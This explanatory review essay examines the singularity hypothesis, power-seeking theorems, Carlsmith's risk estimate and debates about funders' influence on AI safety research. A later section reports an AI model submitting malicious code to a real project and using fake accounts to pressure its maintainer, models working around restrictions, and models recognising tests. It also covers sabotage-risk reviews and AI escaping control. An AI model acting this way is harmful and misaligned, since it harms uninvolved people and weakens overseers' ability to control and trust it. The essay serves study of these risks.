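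This argument depends heavily on the choice of scale. Chess ratings, as Ord noted, are logarithmic, and so are Go ratings. Protein-folding contests score predictions out of 100, and a score with a ceiling can't grow exponentially for long, however good the systems become. So the survey doesn't establish whether intelligence grows slowly or quickly. Thorstad invited critics of these measures to offer others that show consistent exponential growth, and he had seen no plausible ones. A candidate has since appeared in the "time horizon" used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that an AI completes half the time.

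Thorstad also notes that scaling laws in deep learning, which relate a model's error to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, show smaller returns than Chalmers's argument needs. Some researchers expect sudden jumps in ability instead of smooth gains. Thorstad accepts that such jumps happen, but says nobody has developed an argument that one or a few of them would lead to superintelligence.

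### What Turing and Moore's law can prove

These doubts matter only if the arguments for the growth assumption are too weak to overcome them. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines. He supported it by comparing what Alan Turing designed with what an average person designs. Thorstad objects that this example comes from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas or run into bottlenecks. Sceptics can accept that early research had high returns, since they claim only that the returns fall later.

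He also thinks the example confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than Turing but didn't design computers. Chalmers could avoid this problem by talking only about design ability, as his argument allows. But then the example would have to show that a small advantage in design ability produced a machine with a large one, and the machines Turing designed probably had no design ability. Turing's advantage wasn't obviously small, either. The example therefore seems to fail, though the proportionality thesis could still be true.

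Bostrom offered more reasons than Chalmers for expecting each improvement to be easy, and Thorstad goes through all of them. Someone who simulated a human brain on a computer could probably improve it quickly, for example by simplifying the simulation or adding copies of other people's brains, but Bostrom himself expected diminishing returns to set in soon. Feeding the Library of Congress to an AI would make it more useful, but humanity already has the Library of Congress and has not become superintelligent. Thorstad accepts that all this could happen, and that better hardware could be bought, but sees no reason to think it would lead to an intelligence explosion. Bostrom also suggested that a single insight might be enough, or that an AI's general reasoning might one day become good enough for it to improve itself rapidly. Thorstad says these suggestions only restate the hypothesis.

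The main dispute is about Moore's law, which Bostrom used to justify the falling recalcitrance in his worked example. Thorstad objects that sustaining the trend took increasing effort, because research productivity fell eighteen-fold, and that doubling the hardware does not double the intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

The first of these objections is much weaker than it looks. Thorstad counts the effort needed to *double* chip density, but Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more *unit*, and a doubling adds far more units than it used to. At one doubling every two years, chip density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. The effort per doubling rose only eighteen-fold, so the effort for each added transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. Correcting Bostrom's model for this changes recalcitrance from $1/I$ to roughly $1/I^{0.8}$,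 where $I$ is intelligence. After the AI takes over the work, growth then follows $I^{1.8}$ instead of $I^2$, which is still hyperbolic.

The objection about intelligence is the most serious, because nobody has a unit for it, and the same history supports either side depending on the unit. If intelligence rose only linearly while effort rose eighteen-fold, then recalcitrance also rose eighteen-fold, and Thorstad is right. If intelligence rose as fast as transistor counts, Bostrom is nearly right.

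### More difficult ideas, more researchers

One way around this problem is to measure how much research a given set of chips can do instead of measuring intelligence. This also gives the best answer to the claim that ideas get harder to find. Thorstad had written on his blog that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, progress will steadily slow even when AI does all the research. A reader in the discussion of *Summary* replied that this is a mistake, though one the paper avoids. Progress can speed up as long as the amount of research grows faster than its difficulty.

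Ord describes the model behind this reply, which adapts an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let $N$ be the number of researchers and $A$ the level of technology. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,N^{L}A^{1-B}$$

The exponent $L$ measures what extra researchers contribute after allowing for duplicated work. If $L$ is 0.75, twice as many researchers do 1.68 times as much useful work. The exponent $B$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If $B$ is 0.5, each doubling of $A$ takes 1.41 times as much useful work as the one before. With a fixed number of human researchers, any positive $B$ makes growth slower than exponential, which is Thorstad's point. Jones attributed the steady growth of technology to a growing population, which kept supplying more researchers.

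Now suppose that AI can do the research as well as people can, and let $A$ be the efficiency of its software. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers, so $N$ is proportional to $A$ and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{1+L-B}$$

Progress accelerates when $L$ is greater than $B$ and slows when $L$ is smaller. In the table, $L$ is 0.75 and the first doubling takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes $2^{B-L}$ times as long as the one before.

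| Doubling | $B = 0.5$ | $B = 0.75$ | $B = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.1 months | 12 months | 14.3 months |
| Fifth | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Tenth | 2.5 months | 12 months | 57 months |
| All ten together | 62 months | 120 months | 295 months |

Ideas get harder to find in all three columns. A thousandfold gain takes about five years in the first column and almost 25 in the last, so we can't tell which column we are in just from the fact that returns diminish. The size of the gap between $L$ and $B$ matters too. If $L$ exceeded $B$ by only 0.05, ten doublings would take 103 months, not much less than the 120 months they would take without any acceleration.

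Even on the chip figures that Thorstad relies on, progress would have accelerated strongly if each doubling of chip density had also doubled the number of chip researchers. The number of researchers rose eighteen-fold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling needed only about 14% more researchers than the last. With $L$ at 0.75, this puts $B$ at about 0.15. In agriculture, by contrast, if crop yields rose by about half between 1971 and 1991, the figures for research spending put $B$ well above $L$. We can't infer $B$ for AI software from its value for chips or wheat.

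So the model shows that diminishing returns need not slow progress, but it doesn't show that progress will accelerate. It assumes that AI does all the research and that $L$ and $B$ stay the same over a thousandfold rise, although the easy improvements might run out after a few doublings. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) relaxes the assumption that AI does all the research. Its model separates the share of research tasks that AI can perform from the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

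The model also counts only how many AI researchers the chips can run, not how intelligent they are, so Ord calls what it describes an "efficiency explosion". He regards it as a rough lower bound, since AI could also spend some of its effort on becoming more intelligent. Thorstad disputes the claim that there will be a machine thousands of times more intelligent than a person, and a model of efficiency can't establish that claim. The reader of *Summary* conceded this, but thought it would still matter a great deal if AI supplied orders of magnitude more intellectual labour than humans.

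Some AI developers draw on the same economics. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, concludes from the literature that extremely rapid acceleration is possible. One of its sources is a 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of 12 arguments about whether AI will make the economy grow about ten times faster than it does now. That would be roughly 30% a year, enough to double the economy in under three years. Erdil and Besiroglu gave even odds that this would happen by 2100 and stressed how uncertain they were. Thorstad set such economic claims aside as weaker than the singularity hypothesis, though worth taking seriously. The economy could grow that fast if AI did ordinary jobs cheaply, even if no system were much more intelligent than a person.

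### Are a thousand copies a thousand researchers?

Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher at Rutgers University-Newark, and Tom Davidson of Forethought used a model of this kind in *Rebooting the Singularity*, their reply to Thorstad and other sceptics. When Kirk-Giannini posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum for comments, the sharpest criticism was of its default assumption that doubling effective computing power doubles the number of AI researchers. A commenter objected that giving ChatGPT twice the training or thinking time does not make its results twice as good, and that, according to OpenAI's own figures, exponential increases in computing power produce linear gains in accuracy.

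Kirk-Giannini replied that duplicates of an AI researcher would work on many tasks in parallel instead of trying to do better on a single one. He imagined a machine that copies Ava, a talented researcher at a leading AI company. The copies would arrive without new ideas or training, but they could retrain and think of new things. Copying also avoids a problem with hiring from outside, where a company takes the best people first and each new recruit tends to be worse than the last.

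The commenter agreed that a few copies of Ava would increase output proportionally, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "literal groupthink factory" with the same blind spots everywhere. In the commenter's view, science depends on collaboration and fierce disagreement between different people. The commenter suspected that running ChatGPT five times doesn't produce research ideas that are five times as good.

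Both arguments are plausible, and the model can account for this one with a lower $L$ if copies duplicate each other's mistakes. But with $B$ at 0.5, $L$ would have to fall to 0.5 before acceleration stopped, at which point doubling the number of researchers would add only 41% to the useful work. People can test whether a large population of copies is that redundant, for example by giving the same research programme to ten copies and then to a hundred. The redundancy probably also depends on how different developers manage to make the copies.

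### The middle position

Kirk-Giannini had already conceded part of Thorstad's case. The programme of a December 2024 workshop in Hong Kong, AIH Lab's *The Linguistic and Cognitive Capacities of LLMs* (2024), lists his talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, on what survived philosophical criticism. In the abstract, he judged the most extreme takeoff scenarios "highly improbable" but found it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change the abilities of AI systems by enough to matter for safety.

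Kirk-Giannini and Davidson made this into a distinction between a strong and a weak version of the hypothesis. *Rebooting the Singularity* argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has much better arguments behind it, and is less exposed to the objections. Half of the paper argues that the strong version is also plausible, using evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model of when to expect strong growth.

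Most of Thorstad's five reasons don't apply to the weak version, because they are mainly objections to growth that continues for a very long time. If progress accelerates for five doublings and then stalls, the developer ends up with 32 times as much research labour on the same chips. That is far smaller than the gap between humans and mice, and Thorstad would be right that no singularity had occurred. The increase could still be dangerous if the safety work hadn't kept up.

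Several readers of Thorstad's paper had made a similar complaint. One of them asked in the discussion of *Summary* why the growth had to be *sustained*, when a few days of explosive growth might be enough. Thorstad answered that a short burst would resemble the growth of world population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The reader replied that the break comes when humans are no longer the most intelligent agents and no longer control their own fate, whatever happens to growth afterwards.

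This disagreement is partly about definitions. Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis by how much growth it predicts, then shows that its advocates haven't supported growth that large. His opponents mostly worry about losing control of AI, which might take much less growth. But the smaller the explosion, the more the case for catastrophe depends on other claims about what goals the systems have and whether a modest advantage would be enough to achieve them. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's claim that the weak version is nearly as worrying therefore needs the most defense, since the economists' equation doesn't cover it.

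### Where argument runs out

Thorstad's strongest result is that neither Turing nor Moore's law gives good grounds for expecting a thousandfold rise in intelligence. Anyone who expects one needs evidence about the whole range of growth, not only its beginning. The economists' model challenges a different claim, that a self-improving system must eventually slow down because ideas get harder to find. Whether it slows down depends on the values of $L$ and $B$ for AI research, and on how long those values last.

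Published estimates of the returns to software research were shaky. A commenter on *Rebooting the Singularity* noticed that it gave the lower end of one range as 0.082 instead of 0.82, and Kirk-Giannini accepted the correction. Returns above 1 mean acceleration, so even the corrected range of 0.82 to 2.42 included both slowing progress and rapid acceleration.

More precise estimates would still describe only the progress researchers have already observed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), citing Thorstad, calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption and predicts that some kind of friction will bend the curve into an S-shape well before growth becomes infinite. But AI has only just begun to automate AI research, and no one knows at what point friction will start to matter. The paper recommends identifying the likely sources of friction now and measuring them as automation proceeds.

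## 2021 to 2026: the step from superintelligence to catastrophe

Superintelligent systems would not cause a catastrophe if they did what people wanted, so the singularity argument also has to establish that a very capable system would seek power against human wishes and could keep it. Bostrom argued for the first claim informally, with his instrumental convergence thesis. Researchers have since tried to prove the thesis as a theorem, and by 2026 there were also real incidents to compare it with.

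### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the first formal theory, and a leading machine-learning conference published it in 2021. Three of the five authors had support from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy had paid to set up. The paper models a world with a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent moves between states to collect as much reward as it can.

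The main example has eight states. The agent starts in a hallway and makes one irreversible choice, which is to enter the left room, enter the right room or shut down. Past its entrance, the right room has two spots, and the agent can stay at either. The left room also has two, but the agent can stay at only one of them and can visit the other only by going back and forth. If the agent cares only about its average reward over an endless future, the rewards along the way make no difference, and it will choose whichever destination gives the highest average reward.

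Suppose that shutdown is worth 3, each spot in the left room 2, each spot in the right room 1, and the hallway and entrances nothing. This agent shuts itself down. Swapping shutdown's value with that of one spot in the right room makes the agent go right instead. Each reward function that makes shutdown the best choice has its own swapped counterpart in which shutdown is not the best, so shutdown is the best choice in at most half of the possible rearrangements of the values. For these values, it is the single best choice in about 19% of the rearrangements.

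Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised the lower bound in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Because the agent could settle in three other places, at least three-quarters of the reshufflings make it best to avoid shutdown. The share grows with the number of alternatives. They suggested that perhaps one reward function in a million would make it best for the player in Pac-Man to die immediately. They also extended the theory to agents that do not act optimally, as long as changing a parameter such as the goal can redirect them.

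To connect this with power, Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the most reward the agent could collect from state $s$ onwards under reward function $R$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight it puts on the future. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't control the state it is already in. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A spot in the right room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. For a very patient agent, the left room has a power of about 0.58.

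The theorems prove that, in worlds with this structure, most reward functions favour staying on and keeping options open, but not that more power is always the better choice. In another of the paper's examples, one move leads to a power of 3/4 but is best for only a third of random reward functions, while a move that leads to a power of 2/3 is best for the other two-thirds. Turner and colleagues wrote that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. They only conjectured that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and said they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents would disempower anyone else.

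### Why the critics want more than a count

Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* examines how much power an agent would pursue, and how much harm it would do to others to get it. Money would help nearly everyone, and most people pursue some of it, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, and hardly anyone seeks to rule the world. An agent could therefore find power useful without pursuing it regardless of the harm to others. The theorems are about avoiding shutdown, so in Thorstad's view they at most answer the objection that we could just switch a hostile AI off, and don't explain why it would be hostile.

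He also changes the hallway example by replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Since Dreamland offers more options than either room, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If that prediction is right, developers could keep a superintelligence harmless by giving it access to a Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would recognise the trick and not go, then counting options does not predict what agents do, and the conclusion about shutdown loses its support.

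His last objection seems the strongest. There are many more ways to harm an old lady crossing the street than to help her, but that does not mean someone who helps her was lucky to turn out kind, because upbringing does not pick values at random. Training does not pick an AI's goals at random either. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some reward functions are more likely than others in practice. Both sides therefore agree that the theorem needs a further premise about how training shapes goals, but they disagree about how hard it is to get training right.

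In the longer *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad adds that the models treat the agent as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why it should not. He also discusses an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent divides resources among the regions of a universe. The agent drains any region it does not care about, and even one it does care about if the resources would produce more value elsewhere. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out in a reply that states seek power without obliterating all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about people in other states. But in the regional model, a little concern would not always protect a region. That would depend on how fast the agent's other projects ran out of uses for the resources.

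In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow supposes that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random draw from all possible desires, a premise that Thorstad rejects. He finds that in a single choice between two options, the agent is equally likely to pick either. With more options or a series of decisions, it is biased towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that lead to further choices.

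Gallow's game "Take or Wait?" illustrates the bias towards further choices. Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and the agent's desires are random, the first has a one-in-ten chance of being its favourite, so nine times out of ten the agent waits. That looks like the pursuit of power, but the same bias makes the agent much more likely to play Russian roulette in a second version of the game. There, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or accept a one-in-six chance of death and, if it survives, face the same choice again. The bias is therefore not towards survival. It may not be towards getting rid of people either, since the agent would probably have to make more decisions in a world with other decision-makers than in an empty one.

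Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. An option can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they rarely choose either.

The bias towards keeping one's desires best matches Bostrom's list, but it also has critics. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 paper by three philosophers, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because dropping a goal does not mean neglecting any goal the agent still has. That may be right, but an agent that wants there to be many paperclips can predict that there will be fewer if it stops wanting them, which gives it a motive to resist the change. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises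 a more basic problem. The whole argument needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and the paper questions whether existing accounts can support the conclusion that such agents would be dangerous.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Theorems about random goals cannot show how likely a catastrophe is. Carlsmith tried to estimate this in his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, without assuming an intelligence explosion. His main worry is that an AI with bad goals and good plans would work against the people trying to stop it, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

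He is cautious about the usual comparison between humans and chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on us. He notes that chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, while people have a good deal of control over the AI they build.

Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiplied them.

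| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Capable, planning, strategically aware AI is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
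| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called the result "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five probabilities by a fifth would bring the original result to 12.8%, and lowering each by a fifth would bring it to 1.7%. Someone who is now certain of the first two premises but agrees with Carlsmith about the rest would get about 10%.

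Multiplying guesses can also give the wrong total if each guess ignores what the earlier premises imply. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to align, meaning to give the goals its developers intend. If it is hard, premises three to five have probabilities of 70%, 90% and 65%. If it is easy, they have 10%, 40% and 15%. The averages are exactly Carlsmith's 40%, 65% and 40%. But if the third premise is true, alignment is probably hard, so the probability of the fourth rises from 65% to 84%. If both are true, the probability of the fifth rises from 40% to 62%. The total doubles, from 5.1% to 10.3%, without any change of opinion about the world.

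Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so in principle they already allow for this, and he added an appendix on the dangers of arguments with many steps. In practice, people struggle to imagine each premise being true before judging the next. They also seldom assign a premise 99%, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the result. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%. The product leaves out every route to catastrophe that does not pass through all six premises. These errors do not reliably cancel, so the estimate of 5% is most useful for showing which steps Carlsmith doubted most, the third and the fifth.

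Thorstad's reply concentrates on the fifth premise. Bostrom's superintelligence had overwhelming powers, but Carlsmith's systems have more ordinary ones, such as hacking, money, persuasion and perhaps access to weapons. Thorstad says even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with all existing nuclear weapons would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe, so showing that AI could cause a financial disaster or misfire a missile is not enough. He thinks Carlsmith argues too briefly that such abilities could permanently disempower humanity.

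This is a fair complaint about the length of the argument, but the nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, because an opponent would look for survivors and adapt to their defences, which a bomb does not do. Thorstad's point about timing is also less convincing now than when he made it. He warned that safety work done long before powerful AI arrives could turn out to be useless, as work on the rule-based systems of the 1980s would be for deep learning. But by late 2026 AI agents were doing long, complicated tasks on their own, and the systems researchers now study are much more like the ones they worry about.

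The philosopher Adam Bales, whom Thorstad cites, distinguishes three senses of human disempowerment and argues that in several of them people could lose power without an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith assumes the severe sense when he assigns 95% to the last premise.

### What training and testing have revealed

Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) examined the evidence for Carlsmith's premises about misaligned goals and power-seeking. She found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified objectives, but no public example of one seeking power against its developers' wishes. She judged the evidence concerning but too inconclusive for anyone to be very confident that the risk was large or that there was none.

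The exploits she had in mind have occurred, but on a small scale. Thorstad describes a simulated agent whose reward depended on how few unwatered tomatoes it could see, and which learned to put a bucket over its head. A system meant to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one was rewarded for the height of the red brick, so it turned the brick on its end. In other cases the objective was fine, but the agent learned to pursue the wrong goal. An agent trained to open chests with keys learned to seek the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another learned to cut down trees quickly where there were many, and then deforested areas where trees were scarce.

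Thorstad thinks that these failures tell us little about a superintelligence, because they come from simple systems that could not understand what people meant. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and said that its purpose was to save lives and reduce suffering. This is good evidence against the old picture of a machine that carries out a badly worded instruction with disastrous results, but the risk depends on what a model does, which may differ from what it says when asked.

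In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was running a cybersecurity test with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. During the test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to the institute's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, nobody was harmed. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked just as often after learning that its target was a real, uninvolved person. Asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. So the model had the moral understanding that Thorstad relies on, but it attacked anyway.

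Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also mentioned more often that they were being tested. The drop may therefore be partly a real improvement and partly an effect of the models recognising the test, and the result does not show how much each contributed.

Anthropic reported a wider set of cases that October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude models had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended, and in most cases had worked around a restriction when they should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

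These cases go beyond what Hadshar could find in 2023. They show capable models treating rules, and in one case a person, as obstacles to a goal, roughly as instrumental convergence predicts. But the models used forbidden means to pursue tasks that people had set, and nothing in the reports suggests that they sought power for their own later use or lasting control over anyone.

### From incidents to a forecast

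AI developers have started to publish judgements about how dangerous such behaviour is. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the models Anthropic was running in summer 2025 would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Holden Karnofsky, a co-author, had made AI a priority at Open Philanthropy a decade earlier.

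In March 2026 the nonprofit METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted version (METR, 2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study, assessed the chance that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running outside their company's control.

In an August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", but said the evidence might still support the lower rating. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to the report, lists automated AI research and chemical and biological weapons as the other dangers the report assesses.

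METR published its review of the misalignment section in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but METR attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

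METR's reason for the rating matters more than the rating itself. A model that is safe because it is weak will not stay safe as it improves, whereas a well-aligned model might. A low rating in 2026 should therefore give little comfort to someone who expects AI to improve quickly, and more to someone who expects progress to level off soon. Testers can measure whether models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, although the results are harder to trust if a model recognises that it is being tested. Claims about whether a misaligned system could hold on to power against everyone who wanted it back still rely on extrapolation, because no test has come near that situation and one that did would be too dangerous to run.

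## 2023 to 2025: critics of the funders and the evidence on their influence

People who already took the danger seriously paid for much of the research described so far. Open Philanthropy's money helped Stuart Russell start the Berkeley centre that supported three researchers who worked on the power-seeking theorems, and Carlsmith wrote his estimate for Open Philanthropy. In 2023 the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament began discussing extinction by AI, and critics began to ask how much the money had shaped what politicians were hearing.

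Critics of the funders make four complaints. They say that funders choose which questions researchers ask, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, that this talk benefits the AI companies, and that the field reviews its own work outside the normal academic checks. Evidence for one of these complaints often does not support the others.

### Who gets paid to ask

Critics who say that funders influence which questions get studied are not accusing anyone of dishonesty. A donor can leave researchers free to reach their own conclusions and still affect the literature by choosing whom to pay. Suppose that 100 philosophers study AI risk and 50 of them find the singularity argument convincing. If a donor pays 18 of the convinced and 2 of the doubters to write about it, and all 20 publish at the same rate, nine funded papers will support the argument for every one against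 it, even though opinion is evenly split and every author is sincere.

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions to describe how it sustains itself. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights their observations that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and that a fairly small group has a large influence on policy. Fieldwork like this can explain how members come to share assumptions, but it can't establish what they would have studied without the donors.

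Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) concerns the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows. By autumn 2023, the three senators working most closely with the majority leader on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow in their office working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy also gave the think tank RAND more than $15 million in spring 2023. That April, a RAND researcher sent a proposal for licensing advanced AI to a group of policy organisations and said that about 40 congressional staff had already seen it.

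Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices. This reply is slightly at odds with an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022, which said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said the programme valued "ideological diversity". RAND and Georgetown's technology centre, another large recipient, said that funders had no say in their findings.

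Politico established that fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded were helping to write and explain AI policy, but not that they changed any bill. Showing that would require comparing offices that had fellows with similar offices that didn't.

In 2023 the Washington Post ran a similar story about universities, headlined "How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse". According to *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the article, the Post called the danger "purely hypothetical" and quoted critics who thought claims about it sounded more like religion than research. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Politico that reaching students early was smart because the views they form then last a long time. That is plausible, but other academic subjects also recruit students this way.

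Donors can also steer a field through the size of their grants. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) estimates that a computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of people using AI can cost hundreds of thousands. It cites grant programmes from OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute that mainly paid for technical work on alignment. A funder with no opinion about extinction could leave questions about users unanswered by offering grants too small for such studies.

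If donors had taken over the research agenda, the published papers should show it. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, out of nearly 2,800 found in a search. The largest group dealt with models that fail on noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, the category that includes papers on existential risk. The results are broad partly because one of the search terms was "robust", which brings in a lot of ordinary engineering. The search also ended in November 2023 and left out the online forums where much of the work on existential risk appears.

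A larger, newer count gave a similar result. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers, defined to exclude general reliability, rose from 34 to 1,282 a year, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. But of the 2,182 safety papers from those years, only 28 were mainly about keeping control of AI, scheming by AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Interpretability, which studies what goes on inside a model, accounted for 761.

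The donors' favourite topics therefore take up very little of the conference literature. The donors' influence may be smaller than critics think, or it may lie in nonprofits, forums and AI companies, whose work often never reaches a conference. The figures also understate the influence somewhat, because safety donors also fund interpretability and alignment training. A better test would compare the later topics of researchers who narrowly won a grant with those of researchers who narrowly missed one. Nobody seems to have done this for AI safety.

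Some researchers who want the donors' money concede that donors could influence the work. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes an institution to watch for AI escaping human control, with philanthropists as its main funders. It also warns that they are not ideologically neutral, that their assumptions could shape what the institution looks for, and that a narrow group of donors can withdraw support quickly.

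### Extinction against present harms

A 2023 *Nature* editorial asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The complaint is most serious when applied to legislators, who have little time. Venkatasubramanian thought that Congress would deal with AI once and then lose interest, and asked, "if you only have one shot, what do you do?" A bill to license future systems might then use up the chance to regulate biased hiring software.

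*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the premises of the complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. According to this argument, such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, lets companies frame the debate around the future, and draws politicians towards legislation about future AI. The argument's final premise is that anything with these effects distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of existential risk causes these effects. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they see ChatGPT as a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. They also doubt that more investment has to mean less attention to present harms, because some of it could pay for work on them. Uuk works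 at the Future of Life Institute, which funds research on existential risk.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether extinction stories make people care less about AI's present harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, some read about its present harms, some about its benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI might do. The table shows the effect of the catastrophe headlines relative to the control group. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests.

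| Rating | First measured, February or May 2024 | Repeated, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and, if anything, slightly more worried about present harms. Only the last row supports the distraction hypothesis. The fall in the second experiment narrowly missed statistical significance and disappeared in the third. In every group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

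This is good evidence about individual readers, though it comes from a single sitting with five headlines. It is much weaker evidence about institutions, because it is harder for a committee to write two bills than for a voter to worry about two things at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and says that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

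The evidence about institutions is mixed. Silva and Oduro found that ethics research, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, held steady at 5% to 7% of conference papers while safety research grew. At the mainstream conferences alone, its share fell to 4.2% in 2025, below safety's 6.4%. So safety papers did not displace ethics papers overall, although ethics might have grown faster without the competition. In 2024, after a year of public talk about extinction, the European Union completed its AI Act, which regulates uses such as hiring and policing.

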